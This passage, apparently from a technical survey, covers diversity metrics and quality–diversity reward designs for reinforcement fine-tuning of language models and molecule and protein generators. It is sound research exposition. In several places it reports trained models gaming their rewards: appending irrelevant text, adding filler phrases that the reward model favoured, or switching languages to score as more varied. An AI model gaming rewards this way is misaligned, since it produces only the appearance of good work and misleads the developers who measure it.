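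Phrase counts can also miss a loss of variety. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained two Llama models with GRPO, using a reward for quality alone. For the smaller model, the average number of different meanings among its answers to a prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while Distinct-4 barely moved, from 93.9% to 92.8%. For the larger one, the number of meanings fell from 2.95 to 2.31 but Distinct-4 rose from 91.7% to 94.6%, so a developer watching only Distinct-4 would have thought that the model had become more varied.

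### Distances between molecules, proteins and texts

Chemists often compare molecules by their substructures. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of substructures they share divided by the number that occur in either. If they share 3 out of 12, the similarity is 0.25 and the distance is 0.75. The average distance between pairs of molecules in a set is the set's internal diversity.

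Internal diversity does not measure whether the molecules are useful. Preuer, Renz and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet ChemNet Distance*, found that this measure clearly detected a set drawn from one cluster of similar molecules, but not a set chosen for low druglikeness. They propose comparing the average and spread of the whole set's neural network representations with those of real molecules. A low distance requires both realism and variety. However, generators meant to specialise in molecules active on one protein scored much worse, with distances of 24 to 48, against 1.62 for a generator that imitated a broad database. The distance also needs a large sample. Real molecules had an average distance of 76 from the reference set in samples of five and 0.42 in samples of 5,000, so the distance would make a poor reward for a small batch.

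An embedding is a vector that a neural network computes to represent an output, and similar outputs should get similar vectors. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ProteinZero*, use embeddings to train a model that designs proteins. Given a target shape, the model generates a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. The software averages the network's final activations over each sequence and scales the result to a vector z of length 1. The diversity of a batch is then

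D = 1 − (average of cos(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs)

Training subtracts 0.05 · D from the loss. D therefore acts as a regulariser, a term added directly to the loss rather than to the reward. This is possible because D changes smoothly with the model's parameters and so has a gradient, unlike the genre diversity of a finished list.

The embeddings come from the model under training, so training could push them apart without changing the proteins much. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the result with a different measure, the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two sequences differ. For proteins of up to 150 amino acids, diversity was 0.281 before reinforcement fine-tuning, 0.268 after fine-tuning without the regulariser and 0.306 with it. The regulariser hardly affected the success rate, which was 90.1% with it and 90.2% without. Putting the embedding score in the reward instead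 lowered the success rate to 78.7%. These success rates are based on computer predictions of shape and stability, not laboratory tests.

There is a simple way to satisfy D with very little variety. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product, so for two outputs drawn independently from the model,

E[cos(Z, Z′)] = E[Z · Z′] = E[Z] · E[Z′] = ‖E[Z]‖²

The average similarity equals the squared length of the average embedding, so it depends on no other feature of the distribution. If half the outputs have one embedding and half have its exact opposite, the average similarity is zero and the outputs look fully diverse, although there are only two kinds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their regulariser may not penalise this kind of symmetric collapse onto a few modes.

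In a real batch, the two opposite groups can even have a higher D than a set of unrelated embeddings. Eight embeddings all at right angles to each other have a D of 1. Four copies of one embedding and four of its opposite have an average cosine of −4/28, so D is 1.14. Exact opposites may be rare in real embeddings, but different sets of outputs can still have the same average vector, and they then get the same D.

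The Vendi score uses the full table of similarities between outputs. One divides the table by the number of outputs, finds its eigenvalues λᵢ and computes

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result is roughly the effective number of different outputs. Eight unrelated outputs score 8, and two unrelated groups of four identical outputs score 2. With plain cosine similarity, two exactly opposite groups score only 1, so this case needs a different similarity function. Determinant-based measures also use the full table.

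Nonsense can also raise embedding-based diversity scores. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked a model for grammatical sentences that made no sense, a diversity score based on average embedding similarity rose from 26.8 to 42.0.

### Counting different meanings

A more direct approach is to sort the answers into groups and count the groups. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Their measure is

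distinct_k = number of groups among k answers

The researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the best car to buy in 2023. All five answers printed in the paper recommend the same Toyota, so distinct₅ is 1. When eight of the researchers answered the same question, each named a different car.

They automated the grouping by labelling 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and training a classifier on 1,000 of them. The software compares each new answer with one random member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The classifier's accuracy on the other 100 pairs is 79% according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. A mistake can split one idea into two groups or merge two ideas into one. Li, Zhang and colleagues later used a similar classifier in a reward.

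The count doesn't reflect balance, so nine identical answers and one different one score the same as five of each. It also doesn't reflect quality, so a model can get a high count by giving ten different bad answers. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in the comparison, had the most groups per ten answers (6.74), but it ranked below Gemma-2-2B (5.66) when the researchers also scored the quality of each new answer.

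### Token entropy

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its entropy at each position measures how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p · log p

The entropy of a choice between two tokens is 0.69 nats if they are equally likely and 0.33 nats if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The software already computes these probabilities during training, so tracking entropy takes almost no extra computation.

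Average token entropy measures uncertainty about tokens, which can be very different from variety of meaning. Suppose a model starts its answer with one of eight equally likely car names, and the remaining 99 tokens are then fixed. The first token has an entropy of 2.08 nats, so the average over all 100 tokens is only 0.02. Another model always recommends the same car but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 100 positions. Its average entropy is 0.69 nats, over thirty times as high. Rewarding entropy could therefore lead a model to vary its wording without varying its ideas.

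### What pass@k measures

In mathematics and programming, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The usual estimate comes from n attempts at a question, of which c are correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of them contain neither correct attempt. So pass@5 = 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

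Li, Zhang and colleagues use pass@k to measure diversity in competition mathematics, and it does increase with some kinds of variety. Suppose two models each solve an average of 20% of five questions on the first attempt. One always solves the same question and never the others, so its pass@5 is 0.20. The other has a 20% chance on every question, so its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

But pass@k measures whether any attempt succeeds, not how many different ways the model can succeed. The two correct attempts above could be the same proof twice. A model that solves every question gets a perfect score whether it uses one method or ten. Random guessing can also score well when there are few possible answers. With four options, its pass@5 is 0.76.

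### Do these measures agree with people?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested automatic measures of diversity against human judgements. Measures of meaning generally matched those judgements better than phrase counts did, but the evidence is weaker than you might expect from the number of studies.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested how often 12 measures agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets of sentences was more diverse. On their main dataset, embedding measures agreed with GPT-4o 72–81% of the time and self-BLEU 48–53%, where chance is 50%. Much of self-BLEU's disagreement came from bad text. For one of the three models that wrote the sentences, it agreed 74% of the time on good sentences and 28% on nonsensical or shuffled ones. On another dataset, made up of explanations of why a statement was absurd, phrase and embedding measures did about equally well.

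GPT-4o is only a substitute for human judges here. It agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time on 70 pairs of good-quality sets. Agreement among the five annotators had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the embedding measures therefore mean little.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared diversity measures with human judgements by having three people sort ten batches of creative work into clusters. The Vendi score and the paper's own measure, CDiv, each had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the number of clusters, compared with 0.39 for distinct two-word phrases. Ten batches are too few for precise estimates, but the gap is large.

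Another measure is how improbable each answer is to a language model, given the earlier answers. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested this on sets of five human-written responses labelled as high or low in diversity. The measure was 3.7% to 21.0% less accurate than a standard embedding measure. One difficulty was that some low-diversity sets repeated the same dramatic ending, which was improbable in itself.

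People's ratings may also mix diversity with quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, three people rated each set of five stories. One training method produced poor stories, and its diversity relative to the other methods was lower in the human ratings than on the automatic measure. The paper suggests that readers may be reluctant to call a set diverse when its stories are bad. If so, even a measure that separates meanings well can't fully match human ratings of diversity if it ignores quality.

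Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity on collections of 10,000 items. They changed the variety, balance or disparity of the collections in steps, so the correct order of diversity was known. Mean pairwise distance, the text equivalent of ILD, did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which summarises the structure of a graph built from the embeddings, did best overall on Wikipedia sentences. The results for individual measures also changed with the embedding model.

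This is consistent with the finding that average embedding similarity agrees fairly well with GPT-4o. That test used sets of four sentences, and Su and colleagues did not test human ratings. A GRPO group usually has 8 to 64 outputs, so neither test closely matches the setting where the measure would be a reward.

### Choosing a measure

In the table, "nearest neighbours" refers to the average distance from each item to the one most like it. Su and colleagues recommend this measure for variety, but a set made up of two groups of duplicates scores zero on it.

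| Purpose | Measure | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid near-duplicates in one list | Dispersion or nearest-neighbour distance | Relevance, and ILD for the overall spread |
| Recommend more of the catalogue | Coverage and Gini coefficient | Accuracy, and the number of different first items |
| Offer someone several different answers | Number of meaning groups | Quality of each answer, and the size of the groups |
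| Vary the wording | Distinct-n, with equal numbers and lengths of answers | Fluency and meaning |
| Compare large collections of text | Graph Entropy or Vendi score | Results with a second embedding model |
| Find varied molecules or proteins | Tanimoto or Hamming distance | Validity, and the properties the design needs |
| Watch for narrowing during training | Token entropy | Number of meaning groups |
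| Solve a problem within k attempts | pass@k | pass@1, and the number of different correct methods |

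## Combining quality and diversity in one reward

Shuffled or meaningless sentences can score higher on diversity than good ones, so a reward for diversity also has to include quality. How developers combine the two scores affects which outputs training makes more likely.

### Sum, product and gate

Suppose a language model answers a question four times, and each answer has a quality score and a diversity score between 0 and 1. The diversity score is the distance to the most similar of the other answers. Answers A and B are excellent but nearly identical, C is decent and fairly unusual, and D is nonsense. Here are three possible rewards:

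- The sum is quality + λ · diversity, with λ = 1.
- The product is quality · diversity.
- The gate gives the same reward as the sum if quality is at least 0.5. Below that, an answer earns only its quality score.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (and B) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.300 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.095 | 0.10 |

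C gets the highest reward under all three. But under the sum, D scores higher than A and B, and slightly above the group's mean of 1.04. Since GRPO subtracts the mean, training would make D, which is nonsense, more likely and the excellent answers A and B less likely. Under the product, D still scores slightly higher than A, but both are below the mean of 0.14 and would become less likely. Under the gate, A, B and C are all above the mean of 0.8, and D is far below it.

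A smaller λ would correct the ranking in this example, but the margin is small. C overtakes A when λ exceeds 0.75, and D overtakes A when λ exceeds 0.94. The scores also change as the policy learns, so a λ that works early in training may not work later.

The product has no λ to tune, but it depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every quality score wouldn't change how the answers rank on quality, but it would give D the highest product, at 1.1 · 0.95 = 1.045, ahead of C at 0.8. Scores from reward models often have no natural zero. If a quality score is negative, more diversity lowers the product.

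### Giving each answer its own share

It's tempting to compute one diversity score, S, for the whole group and add it to every answer's reward. This has no effect in GRPO. If answer i has quality qᵢ, its reward is qᵢ + λS and the group's mean is (mean quality) + λS. Subtracting one from the other leaves

qᵢ − mean quality

S has cancelled out, so the policy gets the same update whether or not the group was varied. Multiplying by S instead doesn't help much. If we subtract the mean, S only scales the whole update, and if we then divide by the standard deviation, S cancels out completely.

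Each answer therefore needs its own share of the credit. One option is its average distance from the other answers. Another is the leave-one-out share, which is the group's diversity score minus the score without that answer.

Average distance and leave-one-out shares can treat duplicates quite differently. Li and colleagues give an example with four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its average distance is 2/3, while each of the other jokes gets 1. If the group's score is the number of different jokes, it is three. Removing one "bug" joke leaves the score at three, so both have a leave-one-out share of zero, even though removing both would lose an idea.

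### Multiplying quality by difference in meaning

Li and colleagues use average distance in a method called Darling. A classifier decides whether two answers mean the same thing, and each answer earns

reward = quality · (share of the other answers with a different meaning)

This reward can keep several kinds of answer in use. Suppose there are two kinds, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the policy gives the better kind with probability p. An answer of the better kind differs from another random answer with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is 0.9 · (1 − p). The average reward for the other kind is 0.6 · p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.6, and above that the better kind gets less reward. Ignoring noise and any KL penalty, training should settle at 60% for the better kind and 40% for the other. With a reward for quality alone, training would push the better kind towards 100%.

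Nonsense with a quality of 0.1 can get a reward of at most 0.1 here, while the two good kinds of output each get 0.36. A weighted sum with λ = 2 would also keep both good kinds, with a reward of 1.75 each, but a new kind of nonsense would get 2.1, so the model would start to produce it more often.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users, generating eight answers per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. Darling also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The team argues that when a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, the differences are mostly noise, which the division magnifies.

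The table shows the two changes separately for the 8B model. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores are the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the model's answer over a reference answer. The Arena-Hard scores here are for creative writing.

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Different meanings per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
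| Quality | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality · diversity | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality · diversity (Darling) | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Darling produced slightly more different meanings than the original model, which produced 5.28. Only part of Darling's higher quality came from the diversity reward. On AlpacaEval, each change alone added 3 to 4 points, and on Arena-Hard, either one alone produced roughly the whole gain. On Arena-Hard's difficult non-creative prompts, Darling scored 31.1 and GRPO scored 33.9, although the error ranges overlap.

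On the 70B model, Darling scored 80.4 on AlpacaEval and produced 4.26 different meanings, compared with 73.3 and 2.31 for GRPO. A rival method that gives improbable answers more reward reached 69.5 and 3.15. When asked where to look for a leather wallet, the 70B model recommended Amazon all four times before training. After training, it recommended Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

Multiplying the quality and diversity scores rather than adding them made little difference. When Li and colleagues put both scores on the same scale and added them, they got 53.2 on AlpacaEval, 69.2 on Arena-Hard and 5.23 different meanings. Replacing the classifier with a count of new four-word phrases mattered more, because quality was similar but the number of different meanings fell to 3.59.

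### Scoring a group with a determinant

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, propose DQO, which measures diversity with a determinant. It converts each answer into an embedding of length 1 and makes a table, L, of the similarities between all the answers. For two answers with similarity s, the table has 1 on the diagonal and s elsewhere, so

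det L = 1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²

Two unrelated answers score 1, two answers with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and two duplicates score 0. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the two embeddings, or the squared volume if there are more answers. A single pair of duplicates makes the volume zero, however different the other answers are.

Average distance has no such safeguard against duplicates. Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training models to recommend a city to visit and sampling 100 answers from each:

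- With GRPO and no diversity reward, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times.
- With average distance, it recommended four cities, with New Orleans and Asheville making up 85 of the answers.
- With the determinant, it recommended 11 cities, led by Budapest with 45, Chiang Mai with 22 and New Orleans with 19.

The difference between four cities and 11 overstates the improvement, because seven of the 11 appeared only once. The chance that two randomly chosen answers name the same city was about 94% with GRPO, 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant.

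In principle, DQO maximises the total quality of the group plus λ · log(det L). The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one duplicate could outweigh any amount of quality. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding the identity matrix, I, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry. They then give each answer a leave-one-out share:

shareᵢ = log( det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) )

L₋ᵢ is the table without answer i. In a group of four unrelated answers, each share is log(16/8) = 0.69. If all four are identical, each share is log(5/4) = 0.22. The difference is only 0.47, so a difference in quality can still outweigh it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which proposes a different method, states that DQO gives every answer in a group the same reward. That is true of the first formula in Chen and colleagues' derivation, but not of the leave-one-out version they recommend for training.

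Lowering the added constant from 1 to 0.1 raises the effect of the same difference in share from 0.47 to 2.12. Chen and colleagues divided the quality scores by roughly the highest score, so an effect of 2.12 could outweigh most differences in quality. When they tested this setting on general instructions, the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44, while Distinct-4 rose from 0.69 to 0.96.

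With the standard setting, they trained a small Llama model on instructions, summaries and short stories, and a small Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows results for two of these four tasks. For instructions, quality is a reward model's score, and "best of 10" is the highest score among ten answers. For GSM8K, the two columns give pass@1 and pass@10 as percentages.

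| Task and method | One answer | Best of 10 | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, quality only | 5.65 | 8.39 | 0.64 |
| Instructions, entropy bonus | 4.71 | 7.70 | 0.75 |
| Instructions, DQO | 5.92 | 8.74 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K, quality only | 76.8 | 87.9 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K, entropy bonus | 77.0 | 92.6 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K, DQO | 76.3 | 91.2 | 0.42 |

(For instructions, the paper gives DQO's quality as 5.92 in some places and 6.56 in others, apparently for the same settings.)

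DQO worked reasonably well on both tasks, whereas the entropy bonus was slightly better on GSM8K but clearly worse on instructions. However, DQO needed a reward model even for mathematics. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the correct final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score without lowering its reward.

### Setting a quality threshold for each prompt

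The method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, called MoDA, gives a diversity reward only to answers that are good enough. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt five times and a reward model scores the answers. The threshold for that prompt is

threshold = lowest score + c · (highest score − average score)

where c is a constant. If the lowest, average and highest scores are 2, 5 and 9, and c is 0.5, the threshold is 4. A prompt that the starting model handles badly gets a lower threshold, so the policy can still earn diversity rewards on it.

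During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, with an instruction such as "You are role 3". An answer's diversity is half its cosine distance from the nearest of the other five. If the answer reaches the quality threshold, it receives λ = 100 times this diversity, plus a quality reward that levels off for high scores. Above the threshold, the model therefore gains much more reward by making an answer different than by improving it further. Separate penalties apply to answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted. At test time, users can leave out the role to get an ordinary answer.

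*Forty Shades of Blue* compares the gate with simpler rewards on Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks, and distance is the average cosine distance between answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Sum, λ = 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, λ = 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
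| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With λ = 10, the sum produced answers that were almost unrelated and nearly always wrong. With the gate, accuracy did not drop even at λ = 100, because a wrong or meaningless answer should fall below the threshold.

The main version of MoDA increased the distance on open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, it gave 40 different shades, while the starting model gave about 18. But on a task that involved proposing future scientific papers, diversity hardly increased (0.155 to 0.176) and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

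A gate also depends on the accuracy of its quality scorer. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and GLM-4-9B, another trained model, learned to begin its answers with unnecessary phrases. Its quality on NoveltyBench prompts fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and removing the phrases raised it only to 3.30. On the same prompts, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned on gave much more varied answers after training (distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800), but its quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

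### A small bonus for correct answers

When a program can check the answer, the gate can simply be correctness. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use this approach in DIVER, a method for training models on mathematics. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

reward = 1 + λ · min(diversity, 0.65)

λ starts at 0.1 and decreases during training, so the bonus is never more than 0.065. Hu and colleagues measure diversity in two ways. One is the average difference in phrases from the other seven answers in the group, and the other is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the others.

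They also present a proof that the bonus doesn't change which policies are optimal, but the result can't hold for the reward above, because two correct answers that would both earn 1 without the bonus can earn different amounts with it, with more going to the more unusual one. The bonus still can never make a wrong answer earn more than a correct one, since every correct answer earns at least 1 and every wrong one earns 0.

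The small diversity bonus can have a large effect, depending on the other answers in the group. Suppose four answers have a diversity of 0.2 and four have 0.6. If all eight are correct, their rewards are 1.02 and 1.06, with a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.02. GRPO therefore gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as large as if half had been right and half wrong. If four answers are wrong, and two correct answers have each level of diversity, the correct ones get advantages of 0.96 and 1.04, so diversity makes little difference. The bonus therefore has most of its effect on problems that the model already solves every time. This may also explain why Hu and colleagues found similar results with different values of λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ when every answer in the group is correct.

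The bonus had to be limited to correct answers. When Hu and colleagues gave it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Penalising length stopped the growth, but accuracy was still poor.

The table compares DIVER with three other ways of encouraging exploration, all on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last column shows the average difference in phrases between answers.

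| Method | Accuracy | pass@8 | Difference in phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 40.7% | 57.4% | 0.805 |
| Preventing entropy collapse | 41.8% | 58.0% | 0.549 |
| Using pass@k as the reward | 41.5% | 56.3% | 0.441 |
| DIVER | 43.1% | 60.8% | 0.702 |

DIVER also scored highest on three benchmarks outside mathematics, with an average of 58.8% against 56.0% for the best alternative.

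### Remembering earlier outputs

The methods above compare outputs only within one group, so a molecule generator could produce eight different molecules in each group but the same eight every time. This is a problem for chemists, who usually want many promising candidates to choose from.

Later versions of REINVENT offer a diversity filter for this purpose. It stores high-scoring molecules and groups them by scaffold, the core of rings and linking atoms that remains without the side chains. Each group can hold a limited number of molecules. If the limit is 25, the first 25 high-scoring molecules with a given scaffold receive their normal reward and later ones receive none. The policy then has to find other scaffolds to keep getting rewards.

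A filter like this only reduces rewards, so it never gives nonsense a bonus. But changing one atom in a ring can create a new scaffold, so the memory may fill up with molecules that a chemist would consider much the same. The reward also changes during training as the places for each scaffold fill up. The final policy may therefore have moved away from its best scaffolds, which makes the stored collection the useful result rather than the model. That would be a serious drawback for a chatbot, which should give its best answers after training.

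### Does rewarding diversity also improve quality?

Li and colleagues report that rewarding diversity made answers both better and more varied, and they attribute the gain in quality to exploration. GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every answer is wrong. Suppose only an unusual method solves a problem, and 2% of the policy's answers use it. A group of eight then has a 15% chance of including a correct answer. If 10% of answers use the method, the chance rises to 57%, so the policy has many more correct answers to learn from.

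The best evidence comes from mathematics. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base with Darling, using a new classifier to detect whether two solutions follow different strategies. On four competition benchmarks, the smaller model scored 26.9% on pass@1, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and 61.0% on pass@128, compared with 53.4%. The larger model gained 1.9 points in pass@1 and 10.2 in pass@128. Dropping the division by the standard deviation made no difference in mathematics, so that change doesn't explain these gains. The improvements were largest on the hardest benchmark, which fits the exploration explanation.

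Hu and colleagues tested the idea without a diversity reward. They generated twice as many answers as they needed, then trained one model on the most varied half and another on the least varied half. The model trained on varied answers scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. It also had fewer training problems with no correct answer.

More diversity isn't always better. In the DIVER comparison, GRPO with a higher clipping limit produced the most varied answers but had the lowest accuracy. When Li and colleagues rewarded new four-word phrases on mathematics problems, pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. The model had learned to switch languages or comment on the problem's difficulty.

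Chen and colleagues found no clear effect on GSM8K. As λ rose from 0.5 to 5, pass@1 varied between 74.6% and 77.7%, compared with 76.8% for GRPO. The small Llama model's quality on instructions improved at λ = 1, but at λ = 1.5 it fell to 5.47, below the 5.65 it reached when trained on quality alone.

In *Forty Shades of Blue*, which reports the largest gain, MoDA raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 62.9% to 73.2%. Training on quality alone gave only 63.2%, so the diversity reward seems to have helped. But about five-sixths of the increase came from two multiple-choice benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The average gain on the other five was 2.4 points. With thinking turned on, overall accuracy rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

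In the same paper, retraining Darling on Qwen3-8B gave worse results than Li and colleagues got. Average accuracy fell to 57.9% on the paper's own mix of prompts and was 62.7% on prompts from the source Li and colleagues used. These results don't directly contradict theirs, because Li and colleagues trained Llama models for chat and judged them by preference, and a competing team may not have found Darling's best settings. But they suggest the improvement may not carry over to every model and data set.

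Rewarding diversity probably helps most on difficult problems whose answers a program can check, if the diversity measure reflects different methods and not just different wording. The evidence that it improves quality on open-ended tasks is weaker.

### Choosing between them

A weighted sum is easiest to justify when even the worst output is harmless. GPTRec, for example, uses a weighted sum and can only recommend real films from its catalogue. A language model can produce many different kinds of nonsense, which can score highly on diversity, so its weights need much more careful tuning.

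Multiplying quality by diversity avoids having to choose λ, and it worked well for Li and colleagues. But when a question has only one right answer, this reward can favour a wrong answer over a correct one. Suppose seven of eight answers give Einstein's correct date of birth, with a quality of 0.9, and the eighth gives a wrong date, with a quality of 0.2. Each correct answer differs from one of the other seven, so its diversity is 1/7 and it earns 0.9 × 1/7 ≈ 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven, so its diversity is 1 and it earns 0.2. Developers who use this reward should therefore leave such questions out of the diversity training or reward their answers for quality alone.

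A gate is a better starting point for most open-ended tasks, because it is easier to decide what is good enough than how much quality to give up for variety. For mathematics and code, the small bonus for correct answers is simpler and needs no reward model. A determinant is useful when every output in a group should differ from all the others, and it added almost no training time in Chen and colleagues' tests. A memory suits searches for a large collection of outputs, such as candidate drugs, where the outputs found during the search matter more than the final model.

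## Keeping the model close to its pretrained starting point

All the rewards in the previous section rely on a quality score, which training can exploit too. Developers therefore often add another safeguard, a penalty for moving the policy away from the reference model. The reference model already produces fluent text, plausible melodies or valid molecules, so a policy that stays near it should keep qualities that the reward leaves out.

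### The objective and its best policy

The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the average reward:

J(π) = (average of R(y) over outputs from π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. This objective has an exact solution. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, give a short proof, which starts by defining a new distribution:

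π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β · log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

If we put this into the objective in place of R(y), the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so J is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*. This is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

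For example, a recommender might choose between three films:

| Film | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.591 | 0.004 |
| Thriller | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.315 | 0.084 |
| Documentary | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.912 |

At β = 1, the documentary's weight is 0.05 · e¹ = 0.136. The three weights add up to 1.446, so its probability is 0.094. The average reward rises only from 0.34 to 0.40, and the policy moves 0.03 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the average reward reaches 0.96, but the divergence is 2.5 nats and the film with the highest reward has nearly all the probability. The next section explains why this matters for variety.

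### Prior and evidence

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior (a probability for each possibility) by how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the result to get a posterior. The formula for π\* has the same form. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference model as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence and π\* as the posterior. Training then searches for the policy closest to that posterior.

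The analogy with Bayes' rule is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability. Suppose a classifier gives one reply a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and another a 0.3 chance, and the reward is the logarithm of that chance. At β = 1, training should triple the first reply's probability relative to the second's, as Bayes' rule requires. At β = 0.1, the factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, the same as if ten independent classifiers had all produced the same estimates.

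On this view, the penalty helps define the goal. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that this happens even if the reward is perfect. Their view also separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach it in training. But they acknowledge that it gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also provides no way to check whether the reward is good evidence, and a flawed reward gives a flawed posterior.

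### Sequence Tutor's melodies

*Sequence Tutor* was an early demonstration of the method. Jaques and colleagues extracted melodies from 30,000 songs and trained a small network to predict the next note. They kept a frozen copy as the reference model and tuned another copy to maximise

(average reward)/c − KL(π‖π₀)

Multiplying this by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β. They used c = 0.5 for the melodies because they thought it gave the best-sounding results.

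The reward came from a textbook on composition. It encouraged melodies to stay in key, start on the tonic (the key's home note), resolve large leaps, use harmonious intervals, have a single highest and a single lowest note, and introduce short motifs and repeat them. It discouraged melodies that closely resembled themselves one, two or three beats later, and notes that repeated too often. The amounts varied greatly, with a 100-point penalty for each excessively repeated note but only 3 points for a unique highest or lowest note.

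Jaques and colleagues compared three learning algorithms, which all predict the future reward of each possible next note and favour notes with high predictions. Ψ and G use the full KL penalty. Q only adds log π₀, the note's log-probability under the reference model, to the reward. It leaves out the penalty's other term, −log π, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over several notes. The table gives results for 100,000 melodies from each model.

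| | Original | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |

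The heavily penalised repetition almost disappeared, while unique highest notes, with their small reward, became rarer.

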